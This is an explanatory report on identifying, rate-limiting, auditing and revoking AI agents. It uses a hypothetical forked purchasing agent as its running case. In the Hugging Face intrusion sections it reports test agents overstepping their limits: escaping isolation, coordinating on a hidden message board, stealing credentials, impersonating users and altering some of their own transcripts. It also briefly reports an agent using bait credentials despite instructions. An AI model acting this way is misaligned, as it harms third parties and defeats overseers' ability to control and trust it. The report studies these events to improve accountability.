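Anyone can download and run an open-weight model without a company to assign it an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest that the software people use to run such models could request IDs automatically, as web servers can request certificates from Let's Encrypt. This would help honest users, but a criminal could remove that part of the software.

Supporters can argue that services should check IDs, rather than relying on the model to do it. A bank can demand an ID before it moves money, whatever weights the agent runs. This works when the agent needs the bank's consent, but it does nothing to stop an agent that breaks into a computer and little to stop one that passes for a person. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the browser disguise needed only a different name. Services would have to check everyone to keep such agents out, and Hadfield and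 colleagues warn about the burden on people of having to prove that they are not AI agents.

A model fingerprint can't show who ran the model either, because everyone who downloads the same open weights has the same fingerprint. Ramil and colleagues include one in their design so that a service can detect when an operator has swapped the model.

### False and borrowed IDs

Chan and colleagues distinguish three ways to misuse an ID. An attacker can alter it on the way to the service, forge one in an issuer's name, or attach a genuine one to a different instance. Encrypted connections prevent the first, and the issuer's signature prevents the second. Preventing the third requires the issuer to tie the ID to each message the instance sends, for example by signing the two together. A fork that has copied its parent's key still passes this check.

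Owners can also lend their IDs. Chan and colleagues think the risk to the owner's reputation would discourage this, but they see no easy way to stop someone from using an ID to buy a product and then giving the product to someone else. The face check in *Binding Agent ID* makes lending harder, but an owner can still pass the check and then let someone else direct the agent.

The worst outcome may be a false accusation. If people trust IDs too much, an attacker who uses someone else's ID can leave an innocent user to explain the flaws of a system they don't understand. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against treating an ID as the only or conclusive evidence. If `restock-v3:c9e4` appeared in the supplier's log, the supplier would have good reason to ask Alice's company for that agent's records, but the company would still be entitled to show that another program had used the agent's ID.

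## Rate limits when one user can run many agents

A service can limit what agents do to it without knowing who is responsible for them. A rate limit caps how many requests the service accepts from one source in a given time. It stops a single client from using up the server's capacity and slows down password guessing. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) compares a person who orders a pizza in five clicks, about ten seconds apart, with an agent in a data centre that might send all five requests within a second. The limit also has to hold for Alice's 21 agents, so its effect depends on what the service counts as one source.

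### The token bucket

Many services limit requests with a token bucket. The bucket holds at most b tokens, which are just a count and unrelated to OAuth tokens. It gains r tokens per second until it is full, and each request removes one. If the bucket is empty, the service refuses the request or makes it wait.

The requests that pass in any period of t seconds can use only the tokens that were in the bucket at the start, which is at most b, and those added since, which is at most rt. Therefore:

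```
requests accepted in t seconds ≤ b + rt
```

The burst size b lets a client send several requests at once after a quiet spell, and the refill rate r sets the long-run average. With b = 20 and r = 2 per second, the service accepts at most 20 + 2 × 60 = 140 requests in a minute. N copies of an agent with separate buckets can together send N times as many requests, but if they share one bucket, their total over t seconds is limited to b + rt however many copies there are.

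Suppose Alice's supplier uses these numbers, and her 20 sub-agents and the fork 7a all send requests as fast as they can. The table gives the most requests the supplier would accept in a minute, and what happens if the company starts 20 more copies or gets a second key.

| One bucket for each | 21 copies, one key | 41 copies, one key | 21 copies, two keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 140 | 140 | 280 |
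| Instance | 2,940 | 5,740 | 2,940 |
| Principal (Alice) | 140 | 140 | 140 |

With a bucket per instance, the customer in effect chooses its own limit. A bucket per key works as long as the supplier controls how many keys a customer can have. A bucket per principal works in all three columns, but the supplier has to know which requests are Alice's. It can get this from an OAuth token with Alice in the `sub` claim, but not from the shared API key. Because the company's own server issues those tokens, the company could invent extra buyers, so a careful supplier would also cap the company as a whole.

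One agent can use most of the tokens in a shared bucket. Suppose 7a gets stuck in a loop and sends 18 requests per second, while the other 20 agents together send two. Once the bucket is empty, only two of every 20 requests pass. If each request has the same chance of passing, the other agents get 12 requests through in a minute instead of the 120 they need. Adding a smaller bucket for each instance would help. If it limited 7a to one request every two seconds, the others would get 96 of their 120 through. The supplier can set these limits only if it can tell the instances apart, but the company's gateway could set them for any agents whose requests it can distinguish.

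None of these limits would have stopped the 40,000-euro order, because it was a single request. The bucket can limit spending only if each token represents one euro, so that an order for 4,900 euros removes 4,900 tokens.

### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

Signed delegation chains don't cap what sibling agents spend between them, so a budget needs a stricter rule. The limits that a parent gives its children, plus whatever it keeps for itself, may not add up to more than its own limit:

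```
kept by parent + L(1) + L(2) + … + L(n) ≤ L(parent)
```

If every parent follows this rule, the whole tree of agents can never use more than the first agent received, however deep the tree goes. For token buckets, the parent must divide the burst size b and the refill rate r separately. The children's buckets then accept at most b + rt together over any period of length t, the same limit as the parent's bucket alone.

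Suppose the orchestrator has 20,000 euros for the whole task and gives each of 20 sub-agents 1,000. The sub-agents don't have to communicate after that, but sub-agent 7 can't place a sensible order for 3,000 euros even if the other 19 have spent nothing. Dividing a request limit this finely can prevent agents from sending any requests. If 20 sub-agents share a burst size of 20, each bucket holds at most one token. If sub-agent 7 then gives half its share to 7a, neither bucket can hold the whole token needed for a request, so neither agent can send one.

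The alternative is a central counter that every agent must check before it spends. This avoids leaving money unused in one agent's share when another needs it, but every order has to wait for a reply, and all ordering stops if the counter fails. A company can reduce traffic to the counter by lending each agent a small amount and letting it ask for more. If an agent crashes, though, the money it hasn't spent is unavailable until the loan expires. When orders are worth thousands of euros, preventing overspending justifies checking each one centrally. For thousands of small requests a minute, lending is probably better.

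The count has to be kept outside the agents. If 7's context contains the line "600 euros left" when it forks, 7a starts with the same line, and together they can spend 1,200 euros. A gateway that keeps the count can split the 600 euros between them. Even if it doesn't detect the fork, it will stop them at 600 euros in total, because they draw on the same account.

### What websites can count

Alice's supplier has a contract with her company, but a public website deals mostly with strangers and has to guess which requests belong together. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, says sites have usually relied on the network address, the name the browser sends, the user's account if there is one, and other technical details that make up a "fingerprint".

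Agents make most of these less useful. An AI platform sends many users' requests from a small range of addresses, and its agents all run on the same software and hardware. A per-address limit therefore makes those users compete for the same allowance, and a site that blocks the source of an attack may also block all the platform's honest users. An operator who can rent many addresses, however, gets a separate allowance for each.

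The Web Bot Auth proposal would give sites something more reliable to count. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how an agent signs its requests. The operator publishes its public keys at a web address, and each request includes that address and a signature. The site fetches the keys, checks the signature and can then log, limit or block requests by that web address, much as it now does by network address. According to the IETF's record of the draft, the Web Bot Auth working group adopted it in September 2026.

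A valid signature proves that someone with one of the published keys signed certain parts of the request. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anybody authorised the request. Meunier and Major's protocol doesn't cover delegation or identify human users. One address can therefore represent a single agent or a platform with a million users, and Alice's company could put all 21 of its agents behind one address. That would suit a supplier who wanted a single rate limit for the whole company. Cloudflare opposes using the same mechanism to identify a platform's individual users, because sites could then track them.

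The signature may also prove less about an order than it seems to. At a minimum, it covers the name of the site and the address of the keys, but not the page requested or the content sent. Anyone who observes such a request can reuse its signature for a different request to the same site until the signature expires, which Meunier and Major recommend should happen within 24 hours. The signature covers the content of an order only if the agent adds a hash of that content and signs it too. This step is optional, so a supplier would want to require it in case of a dispute over 40,000 euros.

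A misbehaving operator can abandon its address and set up another. The protocol doesn't try to prevent this because it is meant for honest clients that want sites to recognise them. Sites must still guess how many separate parties are behind all other clients.

### One party posing as many

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur analysed this problem for peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files for each other without a central operator. A user might store a file on three computers in case one of them fails or cheats. If one attacker runs all three, the extra copies give no protection. Douceur called forging multiple identities a Sybil attack and argued that nobody can rule it out in a large network unless a trusted authority vouches for the identities.

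Without such an authority, a participant can test newcomers by demanding something that takes resources, such as solving a computational puzzle within a time limit. Douceur proved how little this achieves:

- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. A puzzle that an old phone can solve in time will admit a great many identities from one data centre.
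- If the tests don't all happen at the same moment, the attacker can use the same machine for one test after another and create as many identities as it likes.
- If newcomers can get in because q existing members vouch for them, an attacker who already has q identities can vouch for any number of others.
- If members run their tests at different times, even an attacker with a single weak computer can get several identities accepted. With 100 honest members and five vouchers required, it can get 20.

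Websites have relied on human effort to limit false accounts. A person can solve only one CAPTCHA at a time (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs), so creating 1,000 false accounts used to take a lot of time. But Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) reports that bots now solve these puzzles faster and more reliably than people do. Testing all the accounts at the same time no longer helps either, because an operator can start 1,000 instances of an agent, give each a different account and history, and have them all answer at once. Another convincing identity then costs about as much as running another instance.

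Researchers have not found a general way around Douceur's result. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers on the subject and found that about half either recommended certification, as Douceur had, or described the problem without solving it. How well certification works depends on what the certifier requires. Mozilla argues that a rate limit works only if it depends on something an attacker can't easily get more of, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or an account kept up for a while. If a service gives an account to anyone who fills in a form, a user can open one for each instance, so a limit per account is close to a limit per instance.

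### Three campaigns and 24,000 accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying abilities from its model Claude through distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. One reseller of access ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time, and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned.

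The accounts averaged roughly 670 exchanges each. Some must have done far more, but a cap low enough to stop the campaigns would probably have restricted many ordinary customers too. The false accounts got around limits on volume, but the companies also needed them to use Claude at all, because Anthropic does not sell access to it in China.

Anthropic responded mainly by looking for connections between accounts. It built tools to detect coordinated activity and shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Both measures identify the principal after the fact, because counting use by account had not worked. Anthropic also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which people setting up fraudulent accounts had exploited most often, and began developing ways to make Claude's output less useful for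 unauthorised training. It says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from partners. Anthropic competes with all three companies, and the published evidence comes from Anthropic itself.

Looking for connections between accounts burdens honest customers, because the provider has to monitor them to find the dishonest ones. Websites also burden honest visitors when they respond to bots by demanding an email address or a login.

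### Limits that don't reveal the user

Privacy Pass, an IETF protocol, lets a site enforce a limit without learning who is making the requests. The user's software generates a random number and disguises it. An issuer signs the disguised number without seeing the original, and the software then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. When the user visits a site, the site checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the number before. Even if the issuer and the site compare records, they can't tell which user the number came from.

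The limit comes from the number of tokens each user can get. Cloudflare suggests that an AI platform could ration tokens for agents, for example by allowing each user 100 per hour. The platform knows its users because they log in, and it risks its reputation if it issues too many tokens.

This kind of limit withstands copying unusually well. If agent 7a starts with a copy of agent 7's 100 tokens, the two agents still have only 100 accepted requests between them, because the site refuses any token whose number it has already received. However, each token takes about half a kilobyte of traffic to issue, and a site that detects an attack can't cancel the attacker's remaining tokens.

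Two newer designs replace the stack of tokens with a single credential. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Yun et al., 2026) describes ARC, in which the user's software turns one credential into a fixed number of tokens for each site. The site can't link these tokens to each other, but each produces a tag, and the site can refuse a tag it has seen before. Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) work more like a prepaid card. The credential contains a hidden counter, and after each request the site issues a new credential with an updated count, without learning the count. The site can also lower the count to punish bad behaviour or refuse to issue a new credential.

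| | Single-use tokens | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can 21 agents use one user's allowance at the same time? | Yes, if they divide the tokens | Yes | No, each request must finish before the next |
| What does a fork gain by copying the allowance? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing; whichever copy goes first makes the other's credential useless |
| Can the site reduce the allowance later? | No | Not by itself | Yes |

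ARC looks like the best fit for a team of agents because they can use it in parallel. They would need shared software to track which tokens they had used, since Yun and colleagues warn that reusing an old state lets a site link the requests. But the Privacy Pass group stopped work on ARC on 22 July 2026 because, according to the draft's history, it could not develop an attractive version whose privacy would survive quantum computers. Someone could record today's exchanges and use a future quantum computer to find out who made them.

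In all of these designs, someone must still decide who gets a credential, and a careless issuer brings back the Sybil problem. Apple's version, in use since 2022, relies on the scarcity of its devices. Mozilla objects that if this spread, access to the web would depend on owning expensive hardware from a few manufacturers. It prefers to let many kinds of organisation vouch for users, and has sketched a design for this with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others. A company that already knows a user, such as a VPN provider with paying subscribers, acts as an "anchor" and issues a limited number of endorsements. The user exchanges an endorsement for a credential from a "moderator", which enforces limits for one or more websites. The moderator learns that an anchor it trusts has vouched for the user, but not which one.

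*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) develops the sketch into a draft standard and applies it to agents. An agent can present its user's credential, and if the agent misbehaves, the moderator reduces what that credential allows. The user bears the consequences without the site learning who they are. For Alice, this would work like the bucket per principal in the first table. All her agents would share her allowance, and starting more would not increase it.

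To keep the anchor hidden, a moderator has to give every new user the same access, however strong their endorsement is. Mozilla expects moderators to set the starting limit for the weakest anchor they accept and raise it for users who behave well. The design also doesn't seem to stop someone with a VPN subscription, a phone contract and an old email account from collecting three endorsements and three credentials. That is a much smaller problem than 20,000 accounts, provided that each endorsement takes real money or effort to get.

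In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) apply the same approach to bots in general, including those that don't act for a particular person. They warn that a bot can get several credentials if registration is easy, and that two bots working together can exceed their limits by dividing up the sites they visit. Their draft and MoLE are both early proposals by individuals, and Rescorla and Barnes say theirs has not yet had significant security analysis.

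They also say their system can't support blocking particular bots or auditing a bot's behaviour. The pseudonymous IDs that Hadfield and colleagues propose would let a registry trace an agent to a responsible person, but here even the anchor can't identify whose credential a site has just accepted. Anonymous limits therefore suit agents that read web pages better than agents that place orders, since a supplier with an unpaid bill for 40,000 euros needs to know more than that the buyer was within its limit.

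## Working out afterwards which agent did it

A supplier with an unpaid bill for 40,000 euros has to start from whatever records exist. Its own log shows what was ordered and when. An investigator still has to find out which agent placed the order, which agent planned it, what authority it was placed under, and through which chain of agents a principal delegated that authority.

One agent can plan an act and another carry it out, even when the second is a copy of the first. Suppose sub-agent 7 decides at step 30 to buy 40,000 euros' worth of shelving and forks after step 31. The fork, 7a, starts with that decision in its context and places the order. Someone who reads only what 7a did after the fork will see the order but not the decision, which is in 7's transcript at step 30.

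### Attribution completeness and chain depth

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ask in *Auditable Agents* what a record must contain for an audit to reach a defensible verdict. In their account, the verdict covers the action, its context, whether the action complied with a stated policy, who or what was responsible, and how well the record is protected against later changes.

Two measures have been proposed for responsibility. Attribution completeness is the fraction of actions for which the record gives the full chain of responsibility. Attribution chain depth is the average length of the chains that an auditor can recover.

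To calculate both for Alice's company, suppose each of the 20 sub-agents places one order and 7a places the disputed one. If Alice and the agents in a chain each count as one party, a sub-agent's full chain has three parties (Alice, the orchestrator and the sub-agent) and 7a's has four.

| Record | Orders with a full chain | Completeness | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's log, with one shared API key | 0 of 21 | 0% | 0 |
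| The company's log, if it covers only agents that the orchestrator started | 20 of 21 | 95% | 3.00 |
| The company's log, if it covers every start and fork | 21 of 21 | 100% | 3.05 |

In the second row, the company's software files 7a's order under 7 because the two share a workspace. The average depth is (20 × 3 + 3) / 21, or 3.00. When the fork is recorded, the average is (20 × 3 + 4) / 21, or 3.05.

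The second log's only faulty chain is for the disputed order, yet the log scores almost perfectly on both measures. Weighting the orders by value would give a more useful figure. If the other 20 orders were worth 1,000 euros each, the log would have full chains for orders worth 20,000 of the 60,000 euros, or 33%.

The company couldn't even calculate the 95% from that log alone, because it doesn't know that 7a exists and all 21 orders seem to have full chains. To measure completeness, it needs an independent list of what happened, for example from a test in which engineers create forks on purpose and check whether the log shows them. Nian and colleagues describe a similar problem with phases of a task, such as a retry or an approval. If the log has no entry for a phase, either the phase never happened or nobody recorded it. Explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be necessary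 to tell these cases apart.

Nian and colleagues set a minimum for completeness but use depth only as a diagnostic. This makes sense because a deeper chain isn't better in itself, and a company could raise its average depth by adding orchestrators.

### Rules, approvals and edited logs

Suppose the company requires Alice's approval for any order above 20,000 euros. If its log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether 7a's order broke the rule. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from all the relevant entries, compliance cannot be determined from the record, however many other events it includes.

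*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes a framework for agents in regulated settings. It requires that an auditor be able to determine, for every recorded action, which constraints applied, where the software checked them, what the result was and how the system responded. When several agents work together, "attribution-preserving trace trees" are meant to keep track of which agent is responsible as work passes between them.

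The two approaches would help with different parts of Alice's dispute. A full chain, as *Auditable Agents* defines it, leads from the order to 7a and back to Alice. A SARC record would help explain why the order went through. If 7a had a limit of 5,000 euros and the software failed to enforce it, the fault lies in the check. If no limit applied, the company never set one, and identifying 7a does little to explain the loss. SARC can't show that the company chose sensible rules. As Besanson acknowledges, a system with a badly written rule is "auditable against the wrong specification".

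Besanson tested SARC on a simulated purchasing task with 50 random seeds. SARC executed no actions that broke a hard constraint, as long as the checks were exact. This is evidence about enforcement, but the experiment didn't test whether an investigator could find the agent responsible for a bad order.

A log also has to survive the company's interest in changing it. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection:

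- At level 0, anyone with access can change entries without detection.
- At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- At level 2, each entry is linked to the others by hashes, so a change breaks the links after it.
- At level 3, entries carry digital signatures that an outsider can check.

Even the higher levels need some care if the company controls the whole log. As with a signed delegation chain, the company could rewrite the record before handing it over, unless the supplier or someone else already had a copy of the hashes. Overhead is probably not the main obstacle to better records. In a test by Nian and colleagues, checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

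### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Working out which agent did what was a problem on a much larger scale than in the case of Alice's order. Both companies published accounts of the incident, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a third. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. OpenAI supplied the data, set the dates the investigation could cover and could redact non-public information. The three researchers took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models.

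The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given flaw in a program. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from the internet and from each other, but about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board on an internal service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack.

Many of OpenAI's research workloads originally used the same credential for that service. OpenAI says it set this up deliberately so that agents could fetch software packages. It removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, after an earlier incident, but this didn't give the agents separate identities on the message board. One agent reasoned that anybody could post there under any name.

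The agents also shared the credentials they stole. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. When an agent sent a request with one of them, it impersonated the credential's owner. Hugging Face could connect the request to the owner's account, but could not tell from the credential which of several hundred agents had sent it.

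The published durations differ because they cover different parts of the incident. OpenAI dates the first confirmed disclosure of data from a Hugging Face server to 04:38 UTC on 11 July and the last activity there to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes attackers moving through its systems "over a weekend". *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives about two and a half days inside Hugging Face and four and a half for the whole campaign.

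### How the two companies connected their investigations

After the attack, Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and within hours they produced a timeline and a list of the credentials involved. But when Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it still didn't know which model was behind the attack. It thought the model might be a hosted one whose safeguards had been defeated, or an open-weight one.

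| Date in July (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, which staff link to ExploitGym |
| 20 | The two companies compare evidence and conclude that the incidents are probably connected |
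| 21 | OpenAI discloses its agents' involvement |

OpenAI's investigators had found an account on an outside storage platform where agents kept files for their attacks. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the intrusion. This made a connection possible, but two separate attackers could have stolen the same credentials. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had also found the storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's internal package service. The three matches made a coincidence very unlikely.

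The companies made the connection about nine days after the first data disclosure, four days after Hugging Face's announcement and one day after OpenAI's alert. This was partly luck, since the activity that set off the alert, according to OpenAI, targeted OpenAI's own infrastructure and didn't contribute to the Hugging Face attack. If the agents had stopped after 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to start looking.

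The three matches connected Hugging Face's evidence to an operator, but none identified an agent. Only that operator had the records needed to trace the evidence further.

### From the operator to a model and an agent

OpenAI could identify the models because it had launched the agents and kept their transcripts. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, which OpenAI has since shut down. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a model that OpenAI also sells.

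OpenAI attributes several acts to individual GPT-5.6 Sol agents. One checked that exposed user credentials worked and created a repository with them. Another ran code on a Hugging Face server by repeating an earlier agent's method. A third used a credential from the message board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. OpenAI's customers might care that the commercial model took part at all, even though it ran with fewer safeguards than the version they use.

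Wijk and colleagues traced acts to agents by connecting a copy of the message board, which had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, with about 1,300 agent transcripts. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each agent but no times for individual actions. They therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the actual time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times of the actions in between.

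In a test of this method, about 139,000 known times were hidden and estimated from the others. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes of the true time, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Errors were largest where an agent had rarely seen the time, so the order of two acts close together in time could still be uncertain.

To test the attribution itself, they took 100 random messages and had an AI agent search the transcripts for whoever wrote each one.

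| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

An earlier test shows how much this depended on having the right transcripts. When the investigators had only about 285, selected by OpenAI for signs of the intrusion, they could trace 3 of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found 6 of the 15 with a more detailed search. The later sample covered all kinds of messages, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but most of the improvement probably came from the extra transcripts.

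Some of the remaining gaps came from transcripts that ended too early. In one case, a script that an agent had left running posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript stopped. Other gaps came from restarts that returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent history. Two of the 100 messages came from an agent that had lost its record of writing them. It later saw messages of its own on the board and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. Even an honest agent may therefore be unable to say what it did, so asking it can't replace an outside log.

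The transcripts call for some caution as evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had made small alterations to about 7% of them, though OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see.

The accounts also attribute the main attack differently. OpenAI attributes the principal chain of the intrusion to "an instance" of its research model. Wijk and colleagues trace the first disclosure of server data to an agent called 38148c, and the first commands on a server to another, JAN183411. OpenAI's chronology also mentions several agents, so the difference may come from which steps OpenAI counts as part of the principal chain.

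### Why copies are hard to tell apart

Investigators of human attacks often look for habits, such as a favourite tool or turn of phrase, but copies of one model share most of their habits. On 9 July, one agent created a directory on the message board where others could leave it messages. About five hours later, a second agent did the same, and Wijk and colleagues believe it came up with the idea independently. The similarity was not evidence that one agent had created both directories or that the two had been in contact, and much the same applies to the identical branch names that Anthropic's 30 agents chose.

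Agents also copied each other. After 38148c found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, another agent reproduced the method and posted it to the board, and many more then used it. From then on, investigators could tell from the method that an agent had probably read the board, but not which agent it was.

Names helped more than style in telling the agents apart. The agents chose their own handles, often based on their task number, and Wijk and colleagues found that a handle usually referred to one consistent agent. But several agents could have the same task, and some handles differed by a single letter, such as 23619B and 23619E. Two agents with the same task, the first of which had passed its notes to the second, both had "PHASEONE" in their names, and the investigators at first took it for a stage of a project.

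The agents ran into this problem too. On 13 July, one of them admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys. By the end of the day, 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages.

The signatures made it easier to follow an agent over time, but no outside party had checked who held each key. At least one agent also seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Investigators would have had better evidence if OpenAI's own software had signed each agent's output, using a process the agent couldn't control.

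Alice's company would find it even harder to compare 7 and 7a, because 7a began with all of 7's history, whereas the OpenAI agents had different tasks or at least different histories.

### Using AI to find the agent at fault

People can't read millions of words of transcript for every failed task, so researchers have tried to automate the search. The Who&When benchmark (2025), an early test, contains logs of tasks that teams of agents failed. Human annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the decisive mistake occurred, meaning the mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. A language model reads the log and tries to identify both. Models were much better at identifying the agent than the step.

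The gap is unsurprising, because a team may have only a handful of agents but take dozens of steps. A company that knows only that 7a was at fault can stop 7a. To prevent the mistake from happening again, it needs to know which step went wrong, so that it can tell whether the mistake came from a web page, an instruction or a faulty tool.

The message test by Wijk and colleagues shows the same pattern, with the AI finding 99 agents and 93 exact actions. But the task was easier, because the AI had to find who wrote a known message rather than decide whose mistake caused a failure. The transcripts contain a definite answer to who wrote a message.

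When Wijk and colleagues used AI for questions that required more judgement, they had to check its work and often found problems. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under a harmless description, and the analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

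Most of the analysis also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying but couldn't rule out that it had lied. A company that investigates its own agents may face the same conflict of interest if it uses one model for everything. It would be sensible to have a different model check the analysis too, though that model could also make mistakes.

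The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about 400,000 dollars' worth of computing credits. They say the work would have been infeasible in that time without AI. Few companies would spend that much to investigate a disputed order for 40,000 euros. Recording when each agent started, what started it and what it did would make most of the search unnecessary.

### Acts with several authors

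Even perfect records of the Hugging Face attack wouldn't reveal a single author. Wijk and colleagues describe these contributions:

| Agent | Contribution | Date in July |
|---|---|---|
| PHASEONE10841 | Found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and raised the need for credentials | 9 |
| 38148c | Found working credentials and posted them | 10 |
| 38148c | Got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data | 11 |
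| MARB051 | Left another project and set up a place on the board to organise the attack | 11 |
| JAN183411 | Ran the first commands on a server, then coordinated other agents | 11 |

Neither JAN183411 nor PHASEONE10841 planned the whole attack. JAN183411 took the step that gave access to the wider systems, but it relied on what other agents had found. PHASEONE10841 had started the search for credentials two days earlier, while trying to read one dataset.

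Who&When defines a decisive mistake as one whose correction would have prevented the harm, but that definition is of little help here. If 38148c had stopped, the attack might well have gone ahead anyway, because other agents were also looking for credentials and ways in. The same may be true of every agent in the table. When many copies pursue the same goal, correcting any one of them may change nothing, so under this definition it could be that no agent is responsible.

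*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, offers a better structure for such cases. When agents jointly cause an outcome, it replaces the single chain with a subgraph, the part of the agent network that contributed to the outcome. For the Hugging Face attack, the subgraph would show who posted each credential, who used it and who assigned work to whom. An investigator could then describe each agent's part without choosing one culprit.

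Tracing assignments alone would miss much of this network. Wijk and colleagues had AI analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or an agreed division of labour, while 97 hoped to learn how ExploitGym scored their work. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail, but most agents seem to have joined because they had read about the attack and thought it would be useful. A delegation chain records orders and grants of authority, so it would leave out an agent that read a message and decided to help.

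When agents did assign work to each other, their authority to do so was doubtful. OpenAI had launched every agent, so each agent's task can be traced to the company. But the instructions restricted each agent to a specific flaw in its assigned program, and nobody had authorised any of them to recruit others or attack Hugging Face. An investigator could therefore trace the assignments from agent to agent without finding a person who had approved what the agents did.

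Some of the causes came from decisions by people at OpenAI, or from problems they had missed, and investigators who looked only for the guilty agent would not find them. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. It also pointed to training that had made the research model unusually persistent, and to training runs that had rewarded the use of improvised channels between agents.

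Alice's case has few contributors. If agent 7 made the plan and agent 7a placed the order, the company should record both agents and the step at which each acted.

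## Revoking, suspending and withdrawing agents that share a source

Once Alice's company knows that agent 7 planned the 40,000-euro order and 7a placed it, the company has to decide how much to shut down. If it stops only those two, the other 19 sub-agents may still have the same fault. If it cancels the shared key, all 21 agents stop, including those with ordinary orders to place.

### Seven sanctions, from one instance to a family of models

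The times in this table are rough.

| Sanction | Who can impose it | How fast it works | Whom it hits by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an instance | The operator | Seconds, though actions already under way may finish | Hardly anyone, if the operator picks the right instance |
| Revoke a token | The authorisation server that issued it | At the next request or when the token expires, depending on how services check it | Any copies that use the same token |
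| Revoke a key and everything issued from it | Whoever issued the key | Seconds for the key, longer for the tokens | Every agent that shares the key |
| Suspend an account | The service | Seconds | The customer's staff and its other agents |
| Block an operator | Each service for itself, or a regulator for all | Seconds at one service, days or more across many | Other customers for whom the operator runs agents |
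| Withdraw a model | The developer, if it hosts the model | Minutes to days | Every customer who uses the model |
| Withdraw its descendants | Whoever hosts each descendant | As long as it takes to find them | Users of versions that further training has already corrected |

A party often has to use a broader sanction than the case calls for because it can't apply a narrower one. Alice's supplier can't stop 7a, because 7a runs on somebody else's machines. If all 21 agents use one API key, the supplier's narrowest option is to revoke that key. The model's developer can withdraw a hosted model from every customer but may be unable to tell which requests came from 7a. If the company runs downloaded weights, the developer can't withdraw them.

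When each agent has its own identity, an operator can sanction one without cutting off the rest. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes experiments in which a team of attacking agents and one legitimate agent used a gateway, each with its own signed identity. The gateway offered a false "leaked" credential as bait and revoked any agent that used it. In one trial it cut off three agents, 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving the bait. It then refused 58 further requests from them, while the other agents kept their access. In another trial it revoked the legitimate agent, which chose to use the bait even though its instructions contained the correct key.

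### Actions that continue after a stop

An instance may keep acting after someone stops it. In *Stop Means Stop* (2026), Khan tested six open-source frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK, with small programs that call no model. None reliably prevented further actions after a run was paused, cancelled or timed out. For example, a tool running in a separate thread could finish its work after the framework had reported the cancellation. If 7a has handed its order to such a tool, the order may reach the supplier after the company's screen shows 7a as cancelled.

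Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. The gate blocked all the failures in the tests and added about a millisecond to each write, but it can't block an action that bypasses it.

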